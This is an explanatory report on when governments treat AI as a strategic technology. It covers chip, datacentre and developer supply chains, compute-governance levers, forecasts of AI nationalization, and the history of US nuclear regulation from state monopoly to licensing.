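# Government involvement in strategically important AI, and what regulating chips, datacentres and developers involves

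## What makes a technology strategic, and what AI is built from

A technology is strategic when its effects on a nation's security or economy are too large for a government to leave to the market alone. Oil, jet engines and computer chips have all been strategic at some time. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer candidate, and an unusual one because private companies build nearly all of it. Industry produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index. How long governments will leave AI to private companies depends partly on politics and law, and partly on how strategic AI is and which parts of it a government can control.

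### A test for strategic technologies

Politicians tend to call a technology strategic when they want to protect it. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, proposed a stricter use of the word and wrote it as a formula:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is economic or military usefulness, so freight transport scores higher than high fashion. An externality is an effect on people outside a transaction, which the buyer and seller have no reason to consider. Where such effects are large, companies acting in their own interest will invest too little or take risks that the rest of the country bears. The third factor, nationalization, is the extent to which the effects fall on one nation more than on its rivals. From here on, this report uses "nationalization" in its usual sense, the transfer of a company or industry to state ownership.

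The factors multiply, so a technology that scores zero on any one of them is not strategic. Infantry cannot do without the M240 machine gun, but almost any country can build or buy one, so Ding and Dafoe do not count it as strategic. ITER, the 35-nation fusion reactor project, is important and very hard to copy, but its gains will spread across many countries, so it fails on the third factor. Jet engines pass on all three. They matter to both air forces and airlines, and the know-how builds up so slowly that China's defence firms still trailed the leaders despite state support.

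Jet engines owe their externality to high barriers to entry, which Ding and Dafoe call the cumulative logic. Railways followed the infrastructure logic, because they made farms, factories and labour markets more productive but the railway companies could collect only part of that gain. The third logic, dependency, arises when a country needs something that has few suppliers and few substitutes. In 1941 Japan bought 80% of its oil from the United States, and the American embargo that year devastated Japan's armed forces. Oil shows all three logics. So do chips, since only a few firms can afford to make the best ones, better chips improve every industry that uses electronics, and a handful of factories supply both weapons makers and civilian firms.

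Ding and Dafoe judged in 2020 that the infrastructure logic mattered most for AI, which they saw as a general-purpose technology like electricity. They thought dependency was getting too much attention. Their view of AI as a general-purpose technology has held up well, but their view of dependency is harder to accept in 2026, given how few companies make the chips and how few can pay for the largest models.

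A high score on the test does not prove that intervention will work. In 1986 the US government treated the whole machine-tool industry as strategic and got Japan and other countries to limit their exports. Many of the tools were standard products that no single country dominated, and the limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that were already reducing American dependence on Japan. The test also shows only where a state has reason to act, not whether it will.

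### From a chip design to a released model

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running data through the model and adjusting each number to improve the output. The weights and the code that uses them make up the working model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time, and the company that trains it is called a developer, or lab.

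*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"). It also counts the skilled people who combine them. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) adds energy. Compute is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it.

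The chain begins with chip design. Stanford HAI reports that the American company Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest with their own chips, and China's Huawei has a small but growing share.

Nvidia, Google and Amazon do not run chip factories, so they send their designs to a contract manufacturer, or foundry. For almost every leading AI chip, that is TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking, including chips for phones and cars, is lower, and estimates vary. TrendForce put it at 72.5% for the second quarter of 2026, with Samsung second at 5.9%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Counterpoint Research put it at 75% for the third quarter, as Lahiri reports in *What Is Going On With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?* Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, expected 44%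 for the year, using a wider definition of the industry that includes companies manufacturing their own chips. Intel and Samsung both brought products of the newest, 2-nanometre generation to market before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), though these were processors for laptops and phones.

TSMC depends on ASML of the Netherlands, which TechCentral.ie notes is the only company that sells extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. These machines print patterns onto silicon with light of very short wavelength, and the finest circuits cannot be made without them. The United States has barred China from buying them. China has built a prototype, but a Reuters story carried by Euronext in July 2026 described it as years from production. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies sell. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM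 Market Share* (2026) lists their rounded market shares for the second quarter of 2026 as 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron.

This concentration gives governments leverage, but the firms fall under different governments. The United States has direct authority over Nvidia and Micron, but for ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix it needs Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean help, or has to apply pressure. TSMC's move into the United States may shift that balance somewhat. Lahiri reports that the company has committed $265 billion and that its plant in Arizona already makes Nvidia chips.

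Finished chips go into datacentres, the buildings that house, power and cool them. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 datacentres of all kinds in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) points out that hosting a datacentre does not by itself give a country much control over what is in it, because the advanced chips, frontier models and cloud systems remain American in origin or under American control.

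AI developers often train on compute that other companies own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A government can therefore reach a developer through its cloud provider.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's fleet of AI chips drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Epoch's median estimates for the five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million. The five developers together therefore used only a little over a third of the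 world's AI compute, and rules that bind them alone leave most of it untouched.

The developer controls the training run: it chooses the data and algorithms, and its staff run the process for weeks or months. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training compute for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 10,000 times the figure for GPT-2, released four years earlier. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their largest models or of the datasets used to train them, although independent researchers can still estimate the training compute.

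The developer also decides how to release the model, unless a law restricts that choice. It can keep the weights on servers it controls and sell access, or publish them for anyone to download. Training needs a huge cluster of chips, but a single copy of the finished model may run on a few dozen. Once the weights are published or stolen, neither the developer nor its government can recover every copy.

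### Why governments reach for chips first

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of the inputs to govern, because it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and the product of a concentrated supply chain. They rated the other inputs, and the trained model itself, on the same four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
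| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are the judgements of researchers who favour governing compute, not measurements, but the reasons behind them are concrete. For example, a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips is easier to detect than an algorithm because it draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and needs a large building, a grid connection and permits, all of which leave traces. An owner could still put a datacentre underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite picture of the roof doesn't show what the machines are computing. To learn that, a government needs reports from the operator, which raise privacy problems.

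A resource is excludable if its holder can stop others from using it. Whoever has a chip can cut its power or network connection, and only one customer can use it at a time. Data and algorithms are less excludable, because once someone has published them, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. Talented people are in between. A state can refuse a visa or fund a university course, but a free country cannot ration researchers or forbid them to think about a problem.

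Compute is quantifiable, so an official who knows how many chips a company has can work out what it can train and how quickly. Suppose each chip in that 20,000-chip cluster can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and the cluster runs at 40% of its peak. It then performs 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and would take about 29 days to complete a training run the size of GPT-4's. Several of the compute thresholds now in law, which attach duties to models above a certain amount of training compute, rest on the same kind of calculation.

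Outsiders can only estimate how many AI chips have been sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and in most of its 90% confidence intervals the upper bound is about twice the lower. A regulator with the power to demand sales records could presumably get a much more precise count.

Belfield compares the concentration of the AI supply chain with that of nuclear technology, where suppliers have controlled exports for decades. Each dual-use good on the nuclear exporters' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

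The most serious objection is that all of this works before and during training, whereas the harm comes from the finished model, which has a low detectability rating in the table. Sastry and colleagues accept this. They also warn that better algorithms could let developers do more with fewer chips, that small specialised models can be dangerous without much compute, and that controls give other countries a reason to build their own supply chains. There is some evidence for the first worry. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (weights) than xAI's Grok 4, achieved comparable results on several tests because its training data was carefully selected. However, on a 2025 mathematics competition an OLMo 3 model scored 78.1%, while every other model in the comparison scored above 91%. Efficiency narrows the gap between small and large models,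 but for now developers with a great deal of hardware still get the best results.

### The levers

A lever, in this context, is any legal or practical means by which a government changes what a company does. From lightest to heaviest, the main ones are:

- Information duties oblige a company to tell the government something, for example that it is about to start a large training run.
- Standards and audits set a level of safety or security and let an outsider check that the company meets it.
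- Procurement terms are the conditions a government attaches when it buys AI for its own use.
- Export controls require a government licence before an item or technology goes to a foreign country or person.
- Licensing forbids an activity, such as training or releasing a very large model, until a government permits it.
- Compulsion is a direct order to a private company, for instance to fill the government's orders before anyone else's.
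- Ownership puts the work in the state's own hands, whether the state takes over a company or builds a laboratory itself.

The order is only rough, because an export control that closes off a large market can cost a chipmaker far more than a routine annual licence. One lever can also lead to another. Belfield describes how a duty to notify the government of a training run could become a duty to submit a risk assessment, and eventually a requirement to get a regulator's approval before starting the run.

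## The prediction that governments would step in

A government with the power to intervene in AI companies may choose not to use it. The best-known prediction that the United States will intervene comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. In *IV. The Project* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. He expected superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, by about 2030, and thought it absurd to expect the government to leave that to a start-up. He meant this as a forecast of what would happen, whether or not it was desirable.

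Others expect something milder, but they rely on much the same argument:

1. Advanced AI gives the country that has it a decisive military or economic advantage.
2. Officials come to believe this.
3. Private control leaves risks of theft, misuse or refusal that officials will not accept.
4. Governments have the means to act.

### How well the premises hold

The prediction depends largely on whether AI would give a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a war, and that the whole US arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. Specialists in international security are less sure. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned with the research organisation RAND, considers whether AGI would upset the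 nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive power.

The best evidence so far of a real advantage comes from hacking. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from general release because the model outperforms people at some cybersecurity tasks and could be dangerous if misused. By June there were reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026). The advantage may not last long. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that adversaries, especially states, can match the best models within months.

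However, governments intervene for much less than a decisive advantage. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, even though those chips would not win a war by themselves. A large advantage is enough to explain export controls or reporting duties, and only something like a wartime national project would require a decisive one.

It is harder to judge whether officials believe in such an advantage, because they talk as if they do but mostly don't spend accordingly. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a race to AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). The Trump administration has also compared its Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but Genesis is a programme for using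 AI in science. Its first 278 projects cover subjects such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing, and universities lead 168 of them, according to *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The White House puts total federal commitments to Genesis at more than $5 billion. That is about a twentieth of what the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme cost in a peak year, which The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* puts at 0.4% of US GDP, or about $100 billion in today's terms.

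Later appointments support the same view. In October 2026 President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" on AI, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Choosing an intelligence chief suggests that the White House sees AI as a security matter, although the force will also consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies. The Justice Department has its own task force, whose tasks include advising on rules that promote AI "without burdensome regulation", according to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Officials seem to believe that AI is very important, but they have not drawn Aschenbrenner's conclusion.

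Aschenbrenner expected a delay of this kind. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, and the official committee that followed took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941. The response to Covid was faster. Within weeks of dismissing the danger, American leaders shut down the country and Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP. These examples are a good reason not to treat a slow response as a refusal to act. They also make the forecast hard to refute before its deadline, since any amount of inaction until then is consistent with it.

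They are also cases in which the alarm proved right. Adam Thierer points out in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for sweeping political control. Many of these calls come to nothing. In 2019 Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed treating Amazon, Google and Facebook as "platform utilities" (Reason, *No One Can Control the Future*, 2026), but all three remain ordinary private companies.

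AI developers may be encouraging the belief that governments will step in. The Cairo Review argues that the more their leaders compare AI to weapons, the stronger they make the case for exceptional state authority. It contrasts them with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who recommends his company's chips to his family but does not recommend atomic bombs to anybody. Huang has a commercial interest in selling chips, but his distinction is reasonable. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes a similar case without that interest. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the nuclear comparison focuses attention on weapons at the expense of AI's other uses.

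The premise about risk combines three worries that call for different remedies. Companies most plainly need the state's help to prevent theft. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that stopping a determined foreign state from stealing model weights may be impossible without government help. That help doesn't require control over what a company builds, since an intelligence agency can protect its servers and vet its staff without it. To reduce the harm from misuse, a government can restrict the models or strengthen the hospitals, power grids and software that an attacker would target.

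A government cannot rely on a supplier that is free to refuse. Anthropic let the US military use its models in classified systems but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Those restrictions led to an open clash with the Pentagon in early 2026. Aschenbrenner had already argued that if superintelligence is a weapon, no chief executive should have sole charge of it, any more than Elon Musk should command the nuclear arsenal.

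Governments might also step in for financial reasons, which the list of worries leaves out. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, which would give the government votes, board seats and the power to block decisions. The magazine *Reason* calls it the worst idea he has ever had. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) describes a podcast whose panellists, usually opposed to government intervention, rejected the 50% but thought a state stake of 5–10% realistic. State ownership could also follow commercial failure, as suggested by the title of an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). None of these routes depends on AI being a decisive weapon, so if Washington takes shares in AI companies to spread the profits, that should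 not count as evidence for the security argument.

Several writers on AI safety think that American law already gives the government enough power to act. They argue that the rules on exporting military technology and classifying secrets are so broad that officials would rarely have to use them, because a visit and a hint of legal trouble would secure most companies' cooperation. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a more forceful route through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president allocate scarce materials and make companies accept defence contracts. In theory, the government could take so much computing power for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. She adds that whether this is feasible is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. The claim that existing law is enough is therefore convincing for a warning or a temporary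 order, but much less convincing for a permanent takeover.

A government would find it harder to run an AI project than to stop one. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* (2026) calls AI development and the atomic bomb project polar opposites because the US government began the bomb project in the 1940s, oversaw it and understood the science. With AI, the state would be taking over machines and expertise it did not create. Money is less of an obstacle than it looks, but it would not buy dominance. The New Atlantis notes that another Manhattan Project would cost $100 billion a year, roughly what investors have committed to Stargate, OpenAI's datacentre venture.

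### How far the state would go

In Aschenbrenner's version, the most dramatic, the leading labs agree more or less voluntarily to merge, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers move to a secure site. He expected something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the government, the labs and the cloud companies, and did not think it had to be literal nationalization. The state would keep the military uses, while civilian uses would return to the market, much as Boeing's work on bombers led to the 707 airliner.

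In reply, other AI governance researchers proposed in 2024 that soft nationalization was more likely, with companies staying private while government control over them grows. They expected officials to start with lighter measures such as monitoring and, as their fears grew, to add heavier ones like limits on customers, approval of training runs or government seats on company boards. They saw government ownership as a last resort because it would damage the competition that gave America its lead, the labs are closely tied to some of the world's largest corporations, and a combination of lesser measures would probably meet the government's security aims.

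*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes a still narrower prediction, that the state will take control of strategic applications, with a classified track of AI development for them, and leave control of the underlying technology to others.

The Cairo Review describes three stages of increasing government involvement before formal seizure. The first is visibility, in which developers report on their models, computing clusters and accidents, and let officials test what they build. The second is conditional permission, in which the government gains a say over who may use a model, whether its weights may be published and whether a risky release can go ahead. The third is operational integration, in which labs do classified work in secure facilities, depend on defence contracts and give the state priority in a crisis. Formal seizure becomes a serious option only if these stages fail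 or a crisis occurs.

The essay also names four triggers that could push Washington towards the last stage or beyond it:

- A model crosses a widely recognised threshold, for example in hacking, biology or doing AI research by itself.
- Officials lose visibility, because they learn of a major training run or release too late.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models and demand guaranteed access.
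- A geopolitical shock occurs, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

Mythos was an early version of the threshold trigger, and the NSA's reported use of it looks like the beginning of military dependence.

The stages are useful as categories, but they do not describe a sequence very well. By June 2026 the United States had parts of all three at once. Developers were submitting models for voluntary tests, the government had restricted access to Fable 5 (the public version of Mythos), and Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. The classified work had started without the basic reporting that should have come first, as there was still no general duty to report large training runs to the federal government.

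So far the milder forecast has been more accurate. The leading labs remain separate companies, and according to the Cairo Review, the United States was not close to formal nationalization in June 2026. But Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, since he predicted that the project would start between late 2026 and 2028.

### Objections and replies

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of AI that all these forecasts depend on. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare it to electricity, which hardly affected productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it. They found a similar gap for generative AI, which 40% of American adults used in August 2024 but which accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old, but in 2026 even the journalist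 Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary rules, agreed with them that US growth and unemployment looked normal. If AI spreads this slowly, governments will have time to adapt ordinary regulation and won't face an emergency that justifies a takeover.

However, weapons can matter without first spreading through the economy. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can skip the slow process of adoption, and their 2025 essay explicitly excludes military AI. So the objection is strong against the economic half of the first premise but barely applies to the military half.

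Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands, cannot work as it did for nuclear weapons, because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. That is right for finished models, but training still depends on scarce chips. They instead recommend resilience, for example through better screening of synthetic DNA orders and helping schools and hospitals find flaws in their software. But resilience requires Congress to provide money and many agencies to work together, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a handful of companies. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that this makes restriction tempting, so although their essay opposes state control, it gives one of the better reasons to expect it.

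Governments may also hold back for fear of losing to a rival. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* traces how industry has used the idea of a race with China since the mid-2010s to resist regulation, including a federal data protection law and a package of antitrust reforms in 2022. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* helps explain why such arguments succeed: the harms of information technologies are hard to see, so leaders feel little urgency to control them, especially if control means giving up a national advantage.

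This objection applies to only some kinds of intervention. Fear of China is a reason not to slow American developers down, but it is also a reason to guard their secrets, keep chips from Chinese buyers and get the best models to the armed forces first. A government acting on that fear may interfere heavily with AI companies and still do very little that safety campaigners asked for. The risk of losing foreign customers to China may also limit intervention. The Cairo Review warns that if the US government can delay or withdraw American models without explanation, foreign customers will have a reason to choose Chinese models whose weights they can download and keep.

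The last objection is that governments might struggle to recruit and keep AI staff. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, ridiculed the idea that a government could find affordable, mission-driven staff, given what the leading labs pay. The Chinese government has a similar reason to be careful with China's labs, since a nationalized lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power.

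Under Aschenbrenner's contractor model, AI researchers could keep private-sector pay, just as Boeing's engineers build bombers without joining the civil service. But they would still face the extreme vetting, constant monitoring and reduced freedom to leave that he thought security would require. Some in the industry might accept this in an emergency. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* (2026). But with a core team of only a few hundred people, the project could suffer badly if even a modest number left, and nobody can know in advance how many would.

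### Involvement, control and safety

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing involvement, control and safety. A government is involved in AI when it funds, buys, tests or promotes it. It has control when it can make developers do things they would otherwise refuse to do, or stop them from doing things they want to do. Safety is distinct from both, and means that serious harm becomes less likely.

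The Genesis Mission is government involvement rather than control, since it gives Washington no say over what OpenAI trains next. An executive order in June 2026 went slightly further by inviting developers to let the government examine new models for 30 days before release. The Cairo Review calls the result "state access without formal state control". The government did exercise control that month when it restricted access to Fable 5, although the restriction did not last.

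Almost any government involvement can look like nationalization if writers don't distinguish the two. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) lists equity stakes, subsidies, procurement, export controls and security vetoes, and concludes that the nationalization of AI has already begun. By that standard, American farming is also being nationalized, because it relies partly on subsidies. A forecast that AI will be nationalized is not much use if any subsidy can confirm it.

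Government control does not guarantee safety either. Having fewer developers reduces the chance that one of them will be reckless, but it also concentrates power, and a race between states may be more dangerous than a race between companies. Aschenbrenner thought a government project was inevitable, but he was not confident that it would be competent.

People who want a central project, or think one likely, have therefore tried to design a safer one. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would run frontier training at a single cluster. He argues that having several decision-makers would make misuse less likely, and that a private company lacks the legitimacy to make decisions affecting all of humanity. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a project should exist, but warns that a careless one could damage national security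 more than the present arrangement. She recommends that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of a new model. Staff would report on dangerous capabilities at fixed intervals, whenever training compute grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a predetermined list. Urgent warnings would go through a channel modelled on CRITIC, the American system for alerting the president to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

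Others accept that AI is dangerous and want governments to prevent or postpone superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026). AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes and recommends a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. That would require a great deal of government control, but not a national project.

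### What the cases can test

The argument makes four predictions that past and present cases can confirm or refute.

1. As a technology's strategic importance becomes clear, governments move from asking for information to granting or refusing permission. Reversals count against this. One has already happened: a 2023 order by President Biden made developers report the safety tests of very large models, and Trump revoked it in January 2025, while the models were still improving quickly.
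2. Control lasts longer over physical things that a state can find and withhold than over knowledge that people can copy. Lasting control of freely available software would refute this, and so would a failure to control scarce materials or chips.
3. Governments leave companies in private hands unless there is a crisis or a company keeps refusing what they demand. A takeover in calm conditions would count against the forecasters of soft nationalization. If the leading labs have merged into a state-led project by the end of 2028, Aschenbrenner was right and they were wrong.
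4. When officials themselves judge a capability dangerous and have a lawful way to restrict it, they act within months. If they left the decision to its developer for a year or more, the argument as a whole would be in serious trouble.

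## How nuclear energy went from state monopoly to licensing

Forecasts of a national AI project rely on nuclear energy more than on any other precedent. In 1946 the US Congress made most of the country's nuclear industry government property, and in 1954 it began to let private companies in under licence. But the precedent is weaker than it looks, because the government had created that industry.

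### From the Army to a civilian commission

Most Americans first learned of their government's nuclear industry on 6 August 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. The U.S. Department of Energy's history of the Manhattan Project compares the project's plants, payroll and workforce to those of the American car industry. The Army ran the project under General Leslie Groves, and it employed about 130,000 people at its peak.

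On 3 October 1945, Truman urged Congress to quickly pass the May-Johnson bill, which began as a wartime committee's draft of a peacetime law. The bill proposed a nine-member commission with a strong military presence, and the Army had helped to write it, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Many of the project's scientists had put up with military control during the war but objected to it in peacetime. They also disliked the proposed penalties of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for security breaches. People at the four main project sites agreed to send representatives to meet senators three times a week, according to the American Physical Society. Truman had dropped the bill before the end of November.

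On 20 December 1945, Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a replacement bill that put civilians in charge. Groves opposed it because he thought its security rules were weak and he wanted the armed forces to keep custody of the weapons. The Senate passed it on 1 June 1946 and the House on 20 July. Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August, less than a year after Hiroshima, which was fast for a law of that scope. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), with five full-time members, took over from the Army on 1 January 1947.

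### What the 1946 Act did to each input

The U.S. Congress, in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, set separate rules for materials, plants, inventions, information and people.

The strictest rules covered fissile material (mainly plutonium and uranium enriched in uranium-235), which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The AEC took ownership of all fissile material in the United States, whoever had made it, and the government had to compensate any private owner. Researchers could borrow some, but never enough for a bomb. Congress was less strict about ore. Private companies could still mine uranium, but they needed a licence to sell or export the ore.

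Only the AEC could own a plant that produced fissile material. The one exception was for research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Companies could run the government's plants under contract if they accepted frequent inspections.

The Act barred patents on inventions useful only for producing fissile material or making atomic weapons, and it revoked existing ones, with compensation. Anyone who made a discovery useful for either purpose had to report it to the AEC within 60 days, unless they had described it in a patent application.

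The Act's most unusual idea was "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power, except what the AEC had decided was safe to publish. The definition did not depend on who produced the information, so a physicist working alone with private money would commit a crime by passing on a bomb design if they had reason to believe it would help a foreign country. Lawyers later called such information "born secret". Whether the Constitution would let Congress treat private AI research the same way is disputed. The scientists had objected to ten years in prison, but under the Act a spy who meant to injure the United States could be executed if a jury recommended it. Staff of the AEC and its contractors needed an FBI background check before they could see restricted data.

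The version of the law in force today, U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act* (2025), still has sections on classifying restricted data, but the knowledge needed to build a bomb did not stay secret for long. Soviet intelligence began receiving information from Klaus Fuchs and other agents inside the bomb project in 1942, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. This supports the prediction that states find knowledge harder to control than materials, if control is measured by how long the knowledge stayed secret rather than how long the law stayed in force.

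Congress expected to revise the 1946 Act, acknowledging in its opening section that nobody could yet tell how civilian nuclear energy would affect society. The Act allowed the AEC to license some civilian uses, but only after a report to Congress and a 90-day wait, and it banned licences for anything that produced fissile material. Because an ordinary uranium reactor makes plutonium as it runs, the ban ruled out private nuclear power stations.

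### Private reactors under licence

Congress changed its mind within eight years. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the change mainly to rivalry with other countries, and a shortage of electricity had little to do with it. Britain was making progress with nuclear power, and officials feared that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States. In 1953, AEC commissioner Thomas Murray warned of a "nuclear power race" and said that countries short of energy would drift towards Moscow if the Soviet Union won. President Eisenhower also wanted to show that the technology had peaceful uses, especially after the first Soviet hydrogen explosion. American companies told Congress that they could not make progress without access to the restricted information.

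The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government's monopoly on technical data and made a commercial nuclear industry a national goal. This counts against the prediction that governments move from asking for information to granting or refusing permission as a technology becomes more strategic, because the government moved from ownership to the looser control of licensing while nuclear technology was becoming more important. Fear of a rival contributed to both the closing of the industry in 1946 and its opening in 1954.

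A company needed two licences for a reactor. The company first submitted a safety analysis of its design and site, and if the AEC accepted the analysis, the AEC issued a construction permit. Once the plant was built, the AEC checked that it met the safety requirements and then issued a second licence to load fuel and start operating. Designs varied so much that the AEC could not write standard rules for all of them, so its staff and a committee of outside experts judged each application separately. The construction permit required only "reasonable assurance" of safety, which let building start while some questions were still open. The government continued to own the fuel and lent it to the companies, until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964.

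In 1956 two Democrats in Congress proposed an alternative to licensing, in which the AEC would build six pilot power plants itself. Their bill narrowly failed.

The 1954 Act also gave the AEC the jobs of making weapons, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from it. These jobs came into conflict almost at once. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, an experimental type of reactor, on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside experts reported that there was not enough information to be sure it could run there safely. While the AEC was still considering the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he was going to the ground-breaking ceremony. The commissioners approved a conditional permit by three votes to one, and the AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan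 a copy of the experts' report.

Congress responded in 1957 by making such reports public and requiring a public hearing on every reactor. It did not give promotion and regulation to different agencies until 1974, when it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2024* (Walker and Wellock, 2024).

Even with a licence, the companies' biggest problem was the cost of a serious accident. Private insurers would cover at most $60 million per reactor. General Electric told Congress that without a government scheme it would stop work on a plant it was building in Illinois. The Price-Anderson Act, which became law on 2 September 1957, added $500 million of government cover per accident. Senator Clinton Anderson chose that figure rather arbitrarily, because nobody could estimate the likely damage and he did not want to give the industry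 unlimited cover. The law also capped reactor owners' liability, which helped to attract private investment, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

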